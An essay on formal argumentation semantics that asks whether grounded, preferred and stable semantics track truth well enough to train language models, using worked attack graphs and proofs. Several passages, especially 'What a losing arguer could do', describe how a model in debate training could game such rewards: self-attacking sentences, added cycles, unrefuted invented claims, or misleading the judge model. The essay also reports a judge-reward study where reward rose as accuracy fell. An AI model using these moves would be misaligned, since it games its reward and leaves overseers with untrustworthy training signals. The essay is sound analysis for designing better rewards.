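# Do formal argumentation semantics track truth well enough to train language models?

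## What an argumentation semantics is and what a training target must do

Formal argumentation is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. It usually represents a dispute as a graph, with arguments as nodes and an arrow wherever one argument attacks another. An argumentation semantics is a rule that picks out the arguments in such a graph that a reasoner may accept. Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) gave the field the form that most of it still uses. In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, as it does in most everyday disputes.

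Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have given the theory another use. They can produce arguments for and against almost any claim, and a semantics can be used to decide which side wins. Researchers have also begun to train the models on these results, which makes it important whether the semantics favours true conclusions or merely well-defended ones.

### Attack graphs and extensions

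Suppose that people waiting on a station platform make four remarks:

- A: The train leaves at 9:10, because the timetable on the wall gives that time.
- B: Nobody has changed the wall timetable since last year, so its times are out of date.
- C: A clerk changed the wall timetable this morning.
- D: The train leaves at 9:25, because the railway's app gives that time.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A and D attack each other because they give different times. Not all attacks are mutual. Young (2020), in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, describes a case in which one argument's conclusion contradicts an assumption of another, but the other's conclusion contradicts nothing in the first. C attacks B in this way, because C contradicts an assumption of B, but B's conclusion about the printed times does not contradict C's report about a clerk.

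Formally, an attack graph is a set of arguments paired with a relation that lists which arguments attack which. Once the graph is drawn, the wording of the remarks no longer matters. The semantics rely mainly on three definitions.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. On the platform, {B, D} is conflict-free because B and D don't attack each other or themselves, but it is not admissible because C attacks B and neither B nor D attacks C. The admissible sets are the empty set, {C}, {D}, {A, C} and {C, D}.

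The main semantics each add a condition, and each calls the sets that meet it *extensions*.

| Semantics | A set is an extension if | On the platform | Extensions in any finite graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | it is admissible and contains every argument it defends | {C}, {A, C}, {C, D} | one or more |
| Grounded | it is the smallest complete extension | {C} | exactly one |
| Preferred | it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it | {A, C}, {C, D} | one or more |
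| Stable | it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it | {A, C}, {C, D} | none, one or more |

The set {D} is admissible but not complete. Nothing attacks C, so every set trivially defends it, and a complete extension must include it.

To find the grounded extension, we start with the empty set and apply F until nothing changes, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. Without D, the dispute consists of A, B and C. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments without attackers, and F(∅) = {C}. C attacks B, A's only attacker, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again gives {A, C}, so the procedure stops with the 9:10 departure accepted. With D included, the first step still gives {C}, but C does not attack D, so it does not defend A against D. F({C}) is therefore {C}, and the procedure stops. B is rejected because C, which is accepted, attacks it. A and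 D remain undecided.

Under preferred semantics, a set accepts as much as it can defend, which here means choosing one of the two times. Stable semantics also allows no undecided arguments, so some graphs have no stable extension. Every stable extension is preferred and every preferred extension is complete, but on some small graphs the semantics accept different arguments.

A semantics that allows several extensions needs a further rule for deciding whether to accept a particular argument. *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) describes the two usual rules. *Sceptical acceptance* requires membership in every extension, and *credulous acceptance* requires membership in at least one. Under preferred semantics, C is sceptically accepted, A and D are only credulously accepted, and B is neither. Grounded semantics has a single extension, so the two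 rules give the same result.

Dung conceded that nobody could prove the theory behind these definitions correct, and that he could only support it with convincing examples. He showed that several existing logics for reasoning with exceptions are special cases of the theory, as are solutions to some problems in game theory and the stable marriage problem, which asks how to pair people off so that no two of them would rather leave their partners for each other. These examples are good evidence that the definitions capture a common pattern of reasoning, but they don't show how often the accepted arguments are true, which Dung did not set out to measure.

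### Weights and supports

A plain attack graph cannot record that one argument is more plausible than another, or that one supports another. A *bipolar* graph adds support arrows. A *weighted* semantics gives each argument a number instead of sorting arguments into sets. In the version most common in work on language models, every argument starts with a *base score* between 0 and 1, and the semantics raises or lowers it according to the strength of the argument's supporters and attackers. The result is the argument's *strength*. DF-QuAD and QE are two widely used rules of this kind. On graphs with cycles, the calculation can fail to settle on a value, as *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) notes, so an argument may have no final strength.

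This change makes it ambiguous what a node represents. In Dung's theory, a node is an argument, meaning an inference from reasons to a conclusion. Prakken (2021) observes that applications increasingly treat nodes as statements that can be true or false, and asks anyone who does so to make that interpretation explicit. The distinction matters because a strength of 0.8 could describe either an argument or a statement, and a weak argument can have a true conclusion. For example, a train may well leave at 9:10 even if the only reason given for thinking so is a timetable that is years old.

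### What truth-tracking means

Dung started from the idea that "a statement is believable if it can be argued successfully against attacking arguments". If we apply grounded semantics after each remark in the platform conversation, the claim that the train leaves at 9:10 is accepted after A, rejected after B, accepted again after C and undecided after D, even though the train's actual departure time stays the same throughout.

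*Truth-tracking* is the property of accepting true arguments and rejecting false ones, judged against an independently known answer. In *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation*, Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2026) treat it as the reliable recovery of a ground truth, and use a criminal trial to illustrate the problem. Fingerprints point to suspect X, who has an alibi. A witness saw suspect Y leaving the scene, but visibility was poor. Preferred semantics yields three extensions: one in which X is guilty, one in which Y is, and one that establishes nobody's guilt. All three are internally coherent, but at most one matches what happened.

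So consistency is too weak a test. Being well defended is a stricter one, but it still depends only on the graph. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking arguments, calls this property "structural sufficiency". An argument has it if every one of its attackers is itself attacked. The paper states explicitly that this property does not take truth into account. In the platform example, A and D both pass the test but give different departure times, so a well-defended argument can be false. Persuasiveness differs from both defence and truth. Misra and colleagues found that their scores for well-defended arguments did not correlate with people's judgements of which arguments were convincing, and a convincing argument can be false.

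Under a principle that Baroni and colleagues call *language independence*, a semantics must return the same pattern of verdicts for any two graphs with the same pattern of arrows. They know of no semantics in the literature that violates it. If we replaced the four remarks on the platform with any others that attack one another in the same way, the extensions would stay the same, regardless of which new remarks were true. An extension semantics can therefore track truth only if the choice of arguments and arrows already carries some information about what is true. In a weighted semantics, the base scores can also carry some of this information.

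In their handbook chapter *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin divide reasoning by argument into three stages: somebody builds the graph from a body of knowledge, the semantics selects arguments, and somebody draws conclusions from the selected arguments. The semantics covers only the middle stage, and they warn against treating it as a self-sufficient tool.

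A measure of truth-tracking also has to count the true conclusions a rule accepts as well as the false ones, because a rule that always abstains accepts no falsehoods. Grounded semantics comes close to abstaining entirely in the platform example, where it accepts the remark about the clerk but reaches no conclusion about the passengers' train.

### Three places for a semantics in a system that learns

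In reward training, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward is the *training target*, and over many repetitions the model gets better at whatever raises it. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the reward can record whether the model got it right. Many questions have no answer key, so developers often use another language model to judge the responses.

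A semantics can enter at different points in such a system, and what it has to do depends heavily on where.

The most modest use of a semantics is as a decision rule at answer time, with no training. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents in which several perspectives each propose a response to a query and criticise the others' proposals. The system computes the grounded extension of the resulting attack graph. If the extension contains every proposal, the system combines them. If it contains only one, the system uses that one, and if it is empty, because every proposal attacks every other, the system reports the disagreement. Weighted semantics can fill the same role. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier system, ArgLLMs, in which a language model writes and scores arguments about a claim.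 DF-QuAD turns the scores into a strength for the claim, and the system labels the claim true or false by comparing that strength with a threshold.

A decision rule needs to return a usable verdict on every graph. Grounded semantics does this, but preferred semantics needs a further choice between sceptical and credulous acceptance, and stable semantics may return nothing. The rule should also be right reasonably often on the kinds of arguments the system ordinarily produces. Its mistakes lower accuracy, but they do not compound, because no model is learning from the verdicts.

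Freedman and colleagues also use the semantics during training. Their system takes a claim whose correct label is known (true, false or uncertain), generates arguments on both sides and assigns base scores. The semantics then computes the claim's strength, which the system compares with the label. The training algorithm uses the difference to adjust the model that assigns the scores, and a reward based on the same comparison trains the model that writes the arguments.

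In that position the label supplies the truth, so the semantics does not have to track it unaided, but it does have to pass the correction back. For the scoring model, this means the semantics must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in a base score produces a calculable change in the claim's strength. The algorithm can then work out which scores to move and in which direction. DF-QuAD meets that condition. Extension semantics are a poor fit because an argument is either in a set or outside it, so most small adjustments would change nothing. Rewarding the argument writer requires only a number that separates better outcomes from worse ones. The semantics must also be flexible enough that some attainable set of arguments and scores yields the right label.

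The most demanding role for a semantics is sole judge. Two models argue, the semantics determines which one won, and the winner gets the reward, with no labels anywhere in the process. One distant precedent, which Freedman and colleagues mention, is a 2022 maze experiment in which Ward and colleagues replaced human feedback with reasoning over arguments, but no model wrote those arguments. When models do write them, the semantics has to track truth by itself, and keep doing so as the models get better at winning. A decision rule that errs on one graph in twenty may work well enough unless a model in training can learn to produce the graphs it gets wrong. In that case, the error rate is weak evidence of how well the rule will perform by the end of training.

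In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker language model as judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not to train this model. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at about 73 percent and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers. When rewarded for correct answers instead, the same model peaked at about 77 percent. The decline under the judge's reward is a more serious problem than the small gap between the peaks, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

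A formal semantics would not fail in quite the same way, because it is a fixed calculation whose result does not depend on how confident or long the prose is. But the arguers still choose what goes into the graph. On the platform, anyone rewarded for getting the 9:10 departure accepted has a reason to mention the clerk whether or not there was one, and the remark stands as long as nobody present can contradict it. Something also has to supply the arrows and base scores. In Misra and colleagues' system, a language model supplies the strength of each attack, and in Freedman and colleagues' system, a language model supplies the base score of each argument. The semantics takes these numbers as given. If such a system were the sole judge, an arguer could still gain by misleading the language model, and the semantics would compute its verdict from the wrong numbers.

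## Small attack graphs on which grounded, preferred and stable semantics disagree

Grounded semantics gives a different result from preferred and stable semantics on the platform dispute, which has only four arguments. Even smaller graphs show where such differences come from. In the table, → is a one-way attack and ↔ is a mutual one. The symbol ∅ means that the only extension is the empty set, and "none" means that no set qualifies as an extension.

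| Graph | Attacks | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual attack | A ↔ B | ∅ | {A}, {B} | {A}, {B} |
| Floating conclusion | A ↔ B, A → C, B → C, C → D | ∅ | {A, D}, {B, D} | {A, D}, {B, D} |
| Reinstatement chain | A → B → C | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| Cycle of three | A → B → C → A | ∅ | ∅ | none |
| Self-attack | A → A, A → B → C | ∅ | ∅ | none |

To compare these results with the truth, we can attach a story to each graph and stipulate what actually happened.

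### Mutual attack and floating conclusions

Jon says that his colleague Mira is in Oslo today (A), but Mira's sister says that Mira is in Rome (B). Suppose Mira is in Oslo. As with the two departure times on the platform, grounded semantics leaves both arguments undecided, while preferred and stable semantics each give two extensions, one accepting A and the other accepting B. The extension that accepts A is correct, but nothing in the graph identifies it.

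In larger graphs, the alternative extensions can differ greatly. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical decision with three stable extensions: start treatment X, start treatment Y, or wait for more data. The extensions for X and Y share no arguments, so choosing between them at random would mean guessing the treatment.

Now add two arguments about a meeting room in Mira's office:

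- C: The booking calendar is no guide to the room today, because Mira holds a weekly meeting there at noon and never books it.
- D: The room is free at noon, because the booking calendar is empty.

C attacks D. A and B both attack C, because Mira cannot hold the meeting if she is abroad. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. Preferred and stable semantics each give two extensions, one containing A and the other B. Both A and B defend D by attacking C, so D belongs to both extensions and is sceptically accepted, although neither A nor B is. Logicians call D a *floating conclusion*.

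If Mira is in Oslo or Rome, D is true, but grounded semantics does not accept it. If she cancelled her trip and is about to start the meeting, D is false, but preferred and stable semantics accept it even under the stricter of their two acceptance rules.

In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, Horty (2002) argues that such cases are a problem for the view that a sceptical reasoner should believe whatever every extension supports. In the meeting-room graph, the problem is that the mutual attack only rules out A and B both being right, while the step to D requires at least one of them to be right.

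The risk of that assumption depends on the sources. Suppose each is right with probability p, independently of the other, and we then learn that they cannot both be right. The probability that at least one is right is 2p(1 − p)/(1 − p²) = 2p/(1 + p), which is about 0.89 if p is 0.8 and 0.67 if p is 0.5. So the floating conclusion is probably true if the sources are independent and fairly reliable. The calculation does not apply if Jon and the sister are both relying on the itinerary of the cancelled trip, because then they are both wrong for the same reason.

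Prakken (2002), in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, replies that Horty's counterexamples do not invalidate the pattern, and that some of them depend on hidden assumptions that would defeat the inference if stated. In the meeting-room case, we could add an argument E that both sources are relying on an old itinerary. E attacks A and B, and nothing attacks E. All three semantics then correctly accept E and C and reject D.

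This is a good defence of the semantics as a way of reasoning from a complete graph, but it helps less when interested parties supply the arguments. Someone who gains if D is accepted has no reason to mention the itinerary, and an opponent can mention it only if they know about it.

### Reinstatement

The chain has the same shape as the platform dispute without the app. *Reinstatement* is the restoring of an argument after the defeat of its attacker, as when the clerk's visit restored the timetable. Horty has doubts about this pattern too, and Prakken answers them in the same paper. The problem is that defeating an attacker may not restore the original reason to its full force. Consider three arguments about a lift:

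- C: The lift can carry 1,000 kg, because goods lifts usually can.
- B: The lift can carry less than 500 kg, because it is an old goods lift, and old ones are usually that weak.
- A: The lift can carry at least 500 kg, because old lifts from this manufacturer usually can.

Suppose that an argument from more specific information attacks a more general one that it contradicts. Then A attacks B, and B attacks C. A and C are compatible, so neither attacks the other, and all three semantics accept both. If the true limit is 600 kg, C is false and dangerous. A shows that the limit is not below 500 kg, but the lift is still old, which is a reason to doubt the usual figure for goods lifts. Adding that reason as a separate argument against C would correct the result. Without it, comparing the semantics would not reveal the error, because all three accept C.

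### Odd cycles and self-attacks

Ana says that Ben is an unreliable witness, Ben says the same about Cleo, and Cleo says the same about Ana. Suppose that Ana is reliable and the other two are guessing. We would like to accept Ana's argument, but the grounded extension and the only preferred extension are empty, and there is no stable extension.

A fourth witness, Dan, now joins the circle, so that Cleo accuses Dan and Dan accuses Ana. Preferred and stable semantics now give the same two extensions, one with Ana and Cleo and the other with Ben and Dan.

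Even and odd cycles differ because of how defence is defined. In a simple cycle, each argument has exactly one attacker. To defend an argument, a set must contain the argument two steps back, which is the only one that attacks this attacker. That argument needs the same defence, so the set has to keep adding every second argument. In an even cycle, this process returns to its starting point after collecting half the arguments, none of which attack each other. In an odd cycle, it passes the starting point and eventually collects every argument, including ones that attack each other. The only admissible set in an odd cycle is therefore the empty set, which is not stable because it attacks nothing.

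Baroni and colleagues report that the philosopher John Pollock objected to this unequal treatment in 2001. The objection is reasonable if the goal is to track truth, because a witness's reliability doesn't depend on whether the number of people accusing one another is odd or even.

An argument that attacks itself is an odd cycle of length one. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a murder case in which a witness claims to have seen Alex at the scene but turns out to be unreliable. In the table's letters, the witness's statement is A, which attacks both itself and Alex's alibi, B. The alibi attacks C, the claim that Alex is guilty. Even if the alibi is true, none of the three semantics accepts it, because the only argument that attacks the witness's statement is the statement itself.

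The result here depends a lot on how we draw the graph, even when the facts of the case stay the same. If we removed the self-attack and recorded the witness's unreliability as a separate argument that attacks the statement, all three semantics would accept the alibi and reject the claim of guilt.

### What a losing arguer could do

If a graph has a stable extension, adding three arguments on an unrelated subject that attack one another in a cycle leaves it with none, however clear the original dispute was. A stable extension would have to settle the cycle too, which is impossible. Baroni and colleagues call a graph that can do this to another *contaminating*, and point out that one self-attacking argument is enough. Among the semantics they survey, only stable semantics has this weakness.

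In some applications, it is useful for a semantics to return no extension. A sudoku solver, for example, should return nothing if the puzzle has no solution. In a debate, however, this lets an irrelevant remark cancel the verdict. Suppose that two language models argue and stable semantics sets the reward: 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser, and 0 for both if no extension exists. A model that is about to lose can raise its reward from −1 to 0 by adding a self-contradictory sentence. A careless implementation could even make both models win. If it checks whether every extension contains a model's claim, the check succeeds trivially when there are no extensions.

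Ignoring arguments that have no connection to the disputed claim would block this move, but not a subtler one. In a five-argument graph from the same survey, A and B attack each other, B attacks C, and C attacks D, which attacks E, which attacks C. Preferred semantics returns {A} and {B, D}, so A and B are tied. Stable semantics returns only {B, D}, because accepting A leaves the cycle of C, D and E unresolved, while accepting B defeats C and breaks it. An arguer for B could turn a tie into a win by adding a cycle that only B breaks, without giving any new reason to believe B or doubt A.

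Preferred semantics permits a related trick. Suppose that A and C attack each other and are tied. A's side then adds an argument B that attacks C but is attacked by A. C has no defence against B, so {A} becomes the only preferred extension and the only stable one. B has decided the dispute even though the winning extension attacks it. Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, propose a principle that rules this out: deleting an argument that every extension attacks should not change the extensions. They prove that grounded semantics satisfies the principle but that preferred and stable semantics do not.

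None of these moves works under grounded semantics, but an arguer who cannot win can easily keep the opponent's claim undecided by attacking it with a self-attacking argument, as in the murder case, or with any argument that the claim attacks in return. Whether a model would discover such moves in training is an empirical question, but the rules allow them and a reward of this kind would favour them.

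### Semantics that handle odd cycles differently

*Semi-stable semantics* selects a complete extension if no other complete extension leaves a strict subset of the same arguments undecided. Every finite graph has at least one semi-stable extension, so an unrelated cycle no longer leaves the graph without an extension. When a graph has stable extensions, they are also its only semi-stable extensions. The five-argument trick still works because {B, D} leaves nothing undecided. The three witnesses also remain undecided.

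*CF2 semantics* makes a larger change by no longer requiring a set to defend its members. It works as follows:

1. Divide the graph into groups, called strongly connected components, so that two arguments are in the same group if each can be reached from the other by following the arrows.
2. Start with a group that no outside argument attacks, and choose a conflict-free set from it that cannot be enlarged without creating a conflict.
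3. Delete every later argument that the chosen arguments attack, and repeat the procedure on what is left.

Each possible series of choices produces one extension. For the three witnesses, CF2 returns {Ana}, {Ben} and {Cleo}. In the murder case, CF2 can choose nothing from the group containing only the self-attacking statement, so nothing removes the alibi, and it is accepted. In the five-argument graph, some extensions contain A and one contains B, so B no longer wins.

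One problem with dropping the defence requirement is that a set of arguments can then have inconsistent conclusions. Baroni and colleagues give an example in which John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a two-seat tandem. The arguments that each of them will be on it do not attack one another directly, so a conflict-free set can contain all three along with the fact that they cannot all fit. Admissibility excludes that set, and it guarantees consistent conclusions when the arguments are suitably constructed. CF2 also gives consistent results for the tandem, but when the survey appeared in 2011, nobody had proved that it always does.

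Another problem with CF2 appears in a cycle of six arguments, a to f. Two sensible extensions are {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}. CF2 also allows {a, d}, which leaves out c even though it also leaves out b, the only attacker of c. Cramer and van der Torre designed *SCF2* to prevent this. SCF2 first deletes all self-attacking arguments, then follows the CF2 procedure with the extra condition that an argument must be accepted if none of its attackers is accepted and neither it nor any of its attackers lies on an odd cycle. This removes {a, d} and still allows a choice among the three witnesses. SCF2 also satisfies the principle about deleting rejected arguments.

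These changes make the results depend less on incidental features of the graph's shape, and some of them remove ways to manipulate it. They do not help identify Ana as the reliable witness, because the three witnesses occupy identical positions in the cycle and any rule that uses only the arrows must treat them alike.

### How people judge these graphs

In 2010, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether reinstatement matches how people reason, one on the simple chain and one on its floating version. Their graphs could not distinguish preferred semantics from CF2. Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume later ran two studies that could distinguish the two. Their participants discussed the arguments in groups, which is known to encourage more careful reasoning.

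In the first study, from 2018, CF2 predicted people's judgements significantly better than grounded, preferred and semi-stable semantics did, according to Cramer and van der Torre. The second study, from 2019, used 12 more complicated graphs and 61 participants. This time grounded semantics, CF2 and SCF2 all predicted judgements significantly better than preferred and semi-stable semantics did. SCF2 had the best results, but its lead over CF2 and grounded semantics was not statistically significant.

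Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 participants who often gave incoherent answers. Of the other 49, 22 marked an argument as undecided whenever they saw a reason for doubt, which matches grounded semantics. Most of the remaining 27 agreed with CF2 on 11 of the 12 graphs. On the other graph, which contained a cycle of six arguments, 33 percent gave the CF2 answer and 60 percent gave answers similar to those of SCF2 and preferred semantics.

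This is moderate evidence that many people do not reason as preferred semantics prescribes. The evidence for SCF2 in particular is weaker. The figures for individual graphs cover fewer than half of the original participants, and SCF2 was developed after the experiment, so its success on the six-cycle needs testing on new data.

None of this shows that CF2 or SCF2 is better at finding the truth. The studies scored a semantics by whether it accepted the same arguments as the participants, not by whether those arguments had true conclusions. Both can accept an argument whose conclusion is false. For example, somebody who hears only the three arguments about the lift may well conclude that it can carry 1,000 kg. If a reward were chosen for its agreement with people, training would favour the arguments people accept, including those with false conclusions.

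### When the semantics agree

The disagreements in the table all involve cycles. On a finite graph without cycles, grounded, preferred and stable semantics always return the same single extension. The proof uses the step-by-step procedure for finding the grounded extension:

1. A finite graph without cycles has at least one argument that nothing attacks. Otherwise we could keep moving from an argument to one of its attackers until we met the same argument twice, which would mean that there was a cycle.
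2. Accept every unattacked argument, reject everything that these arguments attack, and remove both kinds from the graph. What remains is also finite and without cycles, so the step can be repeated until no arguments are left.
3. Each argument has now been accepted or rejected, and each rejected argument has an accepted attacker. The grounded extension is therefore stable.
4. Every preferred or stable extension contains the grounded one. None can contain anything more, because the grounded extension attacks every argument outside it.

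Preferred and stable semantics also agree on many graphs with cycles. There is probably no fast way to check whether they agree on an arbitrary graph, so researchers look for simple conditions that guarantee agreement. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) proves several new conditions and recovers older ones as special cases. The two semantics agree on a finite graph if it has no odd cycles. They also agree if every odd cycle contains at least two mutual attacks, as when three people name three different cities and each contradicts the other two.

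Under another of their conditions, preferred and stable semantics agree whenever the arguments can be split into two camps and every attack is between the camps. This condition suits debates between two models. An odd cycle would need at least one attack within a camp, so a debate system could rule out odd cycles by recording only attacks between opposing sides. This would prevent the unrelated cycle, the self-attacking sentence, the five-argument trick and the argument that a side adds only to defeat it. However, an argument that contradicts itself would stand unless the opponent attacked it. Grounded semantics can still give a different answer, because arguments on opposing sides can attack each other.

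A stricter rule would let each new argument attack only earlier ones. The graph would then have no cycles, as in systems that build a tree of objections and replies around a claim, so all three semantics would give the same answer. But whoever speaks last can always add an argument that nothing attacks, and all three semantics will accept it, like the remark about the clerk, whether or not it is true. The lift graph also has no cycles, and all three semantics give a limit that is 400 kg too high.

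## The conditions under which accepted arguments are true

On the lift graph, all three semantics give the same wrong answer. Two conditions would rule out such errors, and they concern both the arrows between arguments and whether the arguments are true. Here, an argument is *true* if its premises are true and its conclusion really follows from them in the case at hand, and *false* otherwise. A true argument always has a true conclusion, but a false argument can have one too.

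### A guarantee and its proof

Let T be the set of all true arguments in a graph. The conditions are:

- *Compatibility*: no true argument attacks a true argument.
- *Full rebuttal*: every false argument has at least one true attacker.

If both conditions hold, T meets the definition of a stable extension. Compatibility makes T conflict-free, and full rebuttal means that T attacks every argument outside it.

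Three steps connect T with what each semantics accepts:

1. The grounded extension lies inside every complete extension. Preferred extensions are complete, so it lies inside all of them.
2. Stable extensions are preferred, so an argument in every preferred extension is also in every stable one.
3. T is itself a stable extension, so an argument in every stable extension is in T.

Young proves the general facts behind steps 1 and 2. With ⊆ for "lies inside", the result is:

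grounded ⊆ sceptical preferred ⊆ sceptical stable ⊆ T

So a reasoner who follows any of these three rules accepts no false arguments but may miss some true ones. The table shows this for four graphs from the previous section, each with a choice of true arguments that meets both conditions.

| Graph | True arguments | Grounded | In every preferred extension | In every stable extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
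| A ↔ B | A | none | none | none |
| A ↔ B, A → C, B → C, C → D | A, D | none | D | D |
| A ↔ B, B → C → D → E → C | B, D | none | none | B, D |
| A → B → C | A, C | A, C | A, C | A, C |

Credulous acceptance has no such guarantee. In the mutual attack, {A} and {B} are both extensions, so a credulous reasoner accepts the false B along with the true A.

Young shows that if every argument belongs to at least one preferred extension, sceptical acceptance, which requires an argument to belong to all of them, accepts only the arguments that nothing attacks. This condition holds whenever all attacks are mutual and no argument attacks itself. So if two parties contradict each other on every point, sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics settles none of them.

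On a finite graph without cycles, the grounded extension includes every true argument, because it is the graph's only stable extension and so must be T.

The result also provides a partial test that doesn't require knowing which arguments are true. If a graph has no stable extension, at least one of the conditions fails. For example, among the three witnesses who accuse one another, Ana's argument is true, while Ben's and Cleo's are false because they rest on guesses. Cleo's argument has no true attacker, because only Ben's attacks it. Having a stable extension proves little, however, because a graph made up mostly of false arguments can have one too.

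Some semantics depend on full rebuttal more than others. In the table's third graph, stable semantics accepts two true arguments that preferred semantics does not. But if A were true and B false, stable semantics would still return {B, D}, while sceptical preferred acceptance would leave A and B undecided. Full rebuttal must fail in that case, because otherwise some stable extension would contain A.

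A weaker condition is enough for grounded semantics, which accepts only true arguments on a finite graph if every false argument has at least one attacker, true or false, that no true argument attacks. The procedure starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the arguments that the set defends. While the set contains only true arguments, it cannot defend a false one, because it would have to attack all of that argument's attackers, including the one that no true argument attacks. So no step adds a false argument. The meeting-room graph meets this condition even if Mira is in neither Oslo nor Rome. In that case, grounded semantics accepts nothing, while the other two semantics accept the false claim that the room is free.

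This does not make the semantics a source of truth. The proof is short because full rebuttal assumes most of what we want to know, which is that the graph already contains a true answer to every falsehood in it. A simulation can assume that the truth is an extension, as Rossie and colleagues do, but in a real dispute somebody has to find and state those answers.

### A missing rebuttal

Suppose that no clerk came to the platform this morning and that the wall timetable is out of date. Suppose also that we ignore the app, and that someone replies to the remark about the clerk (C) that the person at the timetable was a cleaner (R). The attacks are then R → C → B → A, where B is the remark that the timetable is out of date and A is the argument for 9:10. The true arguments are R and B. Both conditions hold, and all three semantics accept exactly R and B. If nobody mentions the cleaner, the graph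 shrinks to C → B → A, and all three semantics accept C and A, which are false, but not B, which is true. One missing rebuttal therefore makes every verdict on the remaining arguments wrong.

A more cautious semantics would not help. Grounded semantics does not accept arguments whose conflicts the graph leaves unresolved, but it still accepts C because nothing attacks C.

A true claim is less likely to be accepted when it faces more false objections. Suppose a true claim faces five false objections and attacks none of them. For each objection, the probability that somebody states a true refutation is 0.9, independently of the others. The semantics accept the claim only if all five refutations are present, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. To reach 95 percent, each refutation would need a probability of about 0.99. If each of the five refutations draws five false objections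 of its own, the claim needs 30 refutations, and at 0.9 each, the probability of having them all falls to about 4 percent.

The probability that all five refutations are present depends on whether they tend to be missing together. It can be as high as 90 percent if the same gap in knowledge would prevent all five, but it is 50 percent if no two are ever missing at once. With two independent attempts to refute each objection, each with a 90 percent chance of success, all five objections are refuted about 95 percent of the time.

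A wrongly drawn arrow breaks compatibility and can also lead the semantics to accept a false argument. Suppose somebody on the platform says, correctly, that the railway put a new frame around the timetable this week. That is consistent with B, but a language model drawing the graph might mistake it for a contradiction and add an attack on B. All three semantics would then reject B, which is true, and accept the 9:10 departure, which is false.

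One response is to consider attacks that nobody has made yet. *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength* (Prakken, 2024) measures an argument's strength by the number of ways it could be successfully attacked if the graph grew. This takes into account what the graph may lack, which the extensions of the existing graph cannot do. But the count includes false attacks, so a true claim on a subject that offers many possible objections could score worse than a false claim on a narrow one.

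### One graph with two truths

Take the simplest possible dispute, B → A, and give it two different contents.

| | A | B | True argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | The shop is open, because the sign on the door says so. | The sign is out of date, because the shop closed for good last month. | B |
| Museum | The museum is open, because its website says so. | The website is wrong for today, because today is a public holiday. | A |

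In the museum's case, the holiday is tomorrow. The correct answer is {B} for the shop and {A} for the museum. Any rule that uses only the arrows must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot be right about both.

It also limits how accurate such a rule can be on average. If B is the true argument in a proportion q of the disputes with this graph, and A in the rest, no arrow-only rule can give the full correct answer more often than the larger of q and 1 − q. Grounded, preferred and stable semantics all choose B, so they are right in a proportion q of these disputes. Choosing B is reasonable when the arguers are well informed and quick to answer false objections, because an objection that survives is then probably true. It is less reasonable when arguers look for objections that are hard to refute. Because q depends on who is arguing and what they know, a semantics that does well in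 one setting may do badly in another.

### What consistency leaves undecided

So far the arrows have come from somebody's reading of the remarks, but they can also come from logic applied to a *knowledge base*, a finite set of formulas that may contradict one another. An argument is a consistent set of these formulas, called its support, together with a conclusion that follows from the support but not from any proper subset of it. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is equivalent to the negation of a formula in the other's support.

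*On the Relation Between Argumentation and Non-Monotonic Coherence-Based Entailment* (Cayrol, 1995) shows that, for graphs built in this way, the stable extensions correspond one for one to the *maximal consistent subsets* of the knowledge base. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent set of formulas from the base to which no other formula in the base can be added without a contradiction. Each stable extension consists of all the arguments that can be built from one such subset. *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation* (Vesic, 2014) proves the same for preferred semantics and for two other definitions of attack. Semantics with a single extension, such as grounded, cannot match the subsets one for one, because there are often several subsets.

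Half of the proof closely resembles the argument about T. Let S be a maximal consistent subset. Arguments built from S cannot attack one another, because S is consistent. Any argument not built from S uses some formula φ that is not in S. Adding φ to S would cause a contradiction, so S implies that φ is false, and an argument built from S attacks the outside argument. So every maximal consistent subset, however many falsehoods it contains, passes the same test as T.

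Consider a base with three formulas:

- p: The timetable is current.
- q: If the timetable is current, the train leaves at 9:10.
- r: The train does not leave at 9:10.

Suppose any two of the formulas p, q and r are consistent, but all three together are not. The maximal consistent subsets are {p, q}, {p, r} and {q, r}, and each corresponds to a stable extension. We can deduce that at least one of the formulas is false, but not which one. A base containing ten unrelated statements and their negations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maximal consistent subsets, only one of which is entirely true.

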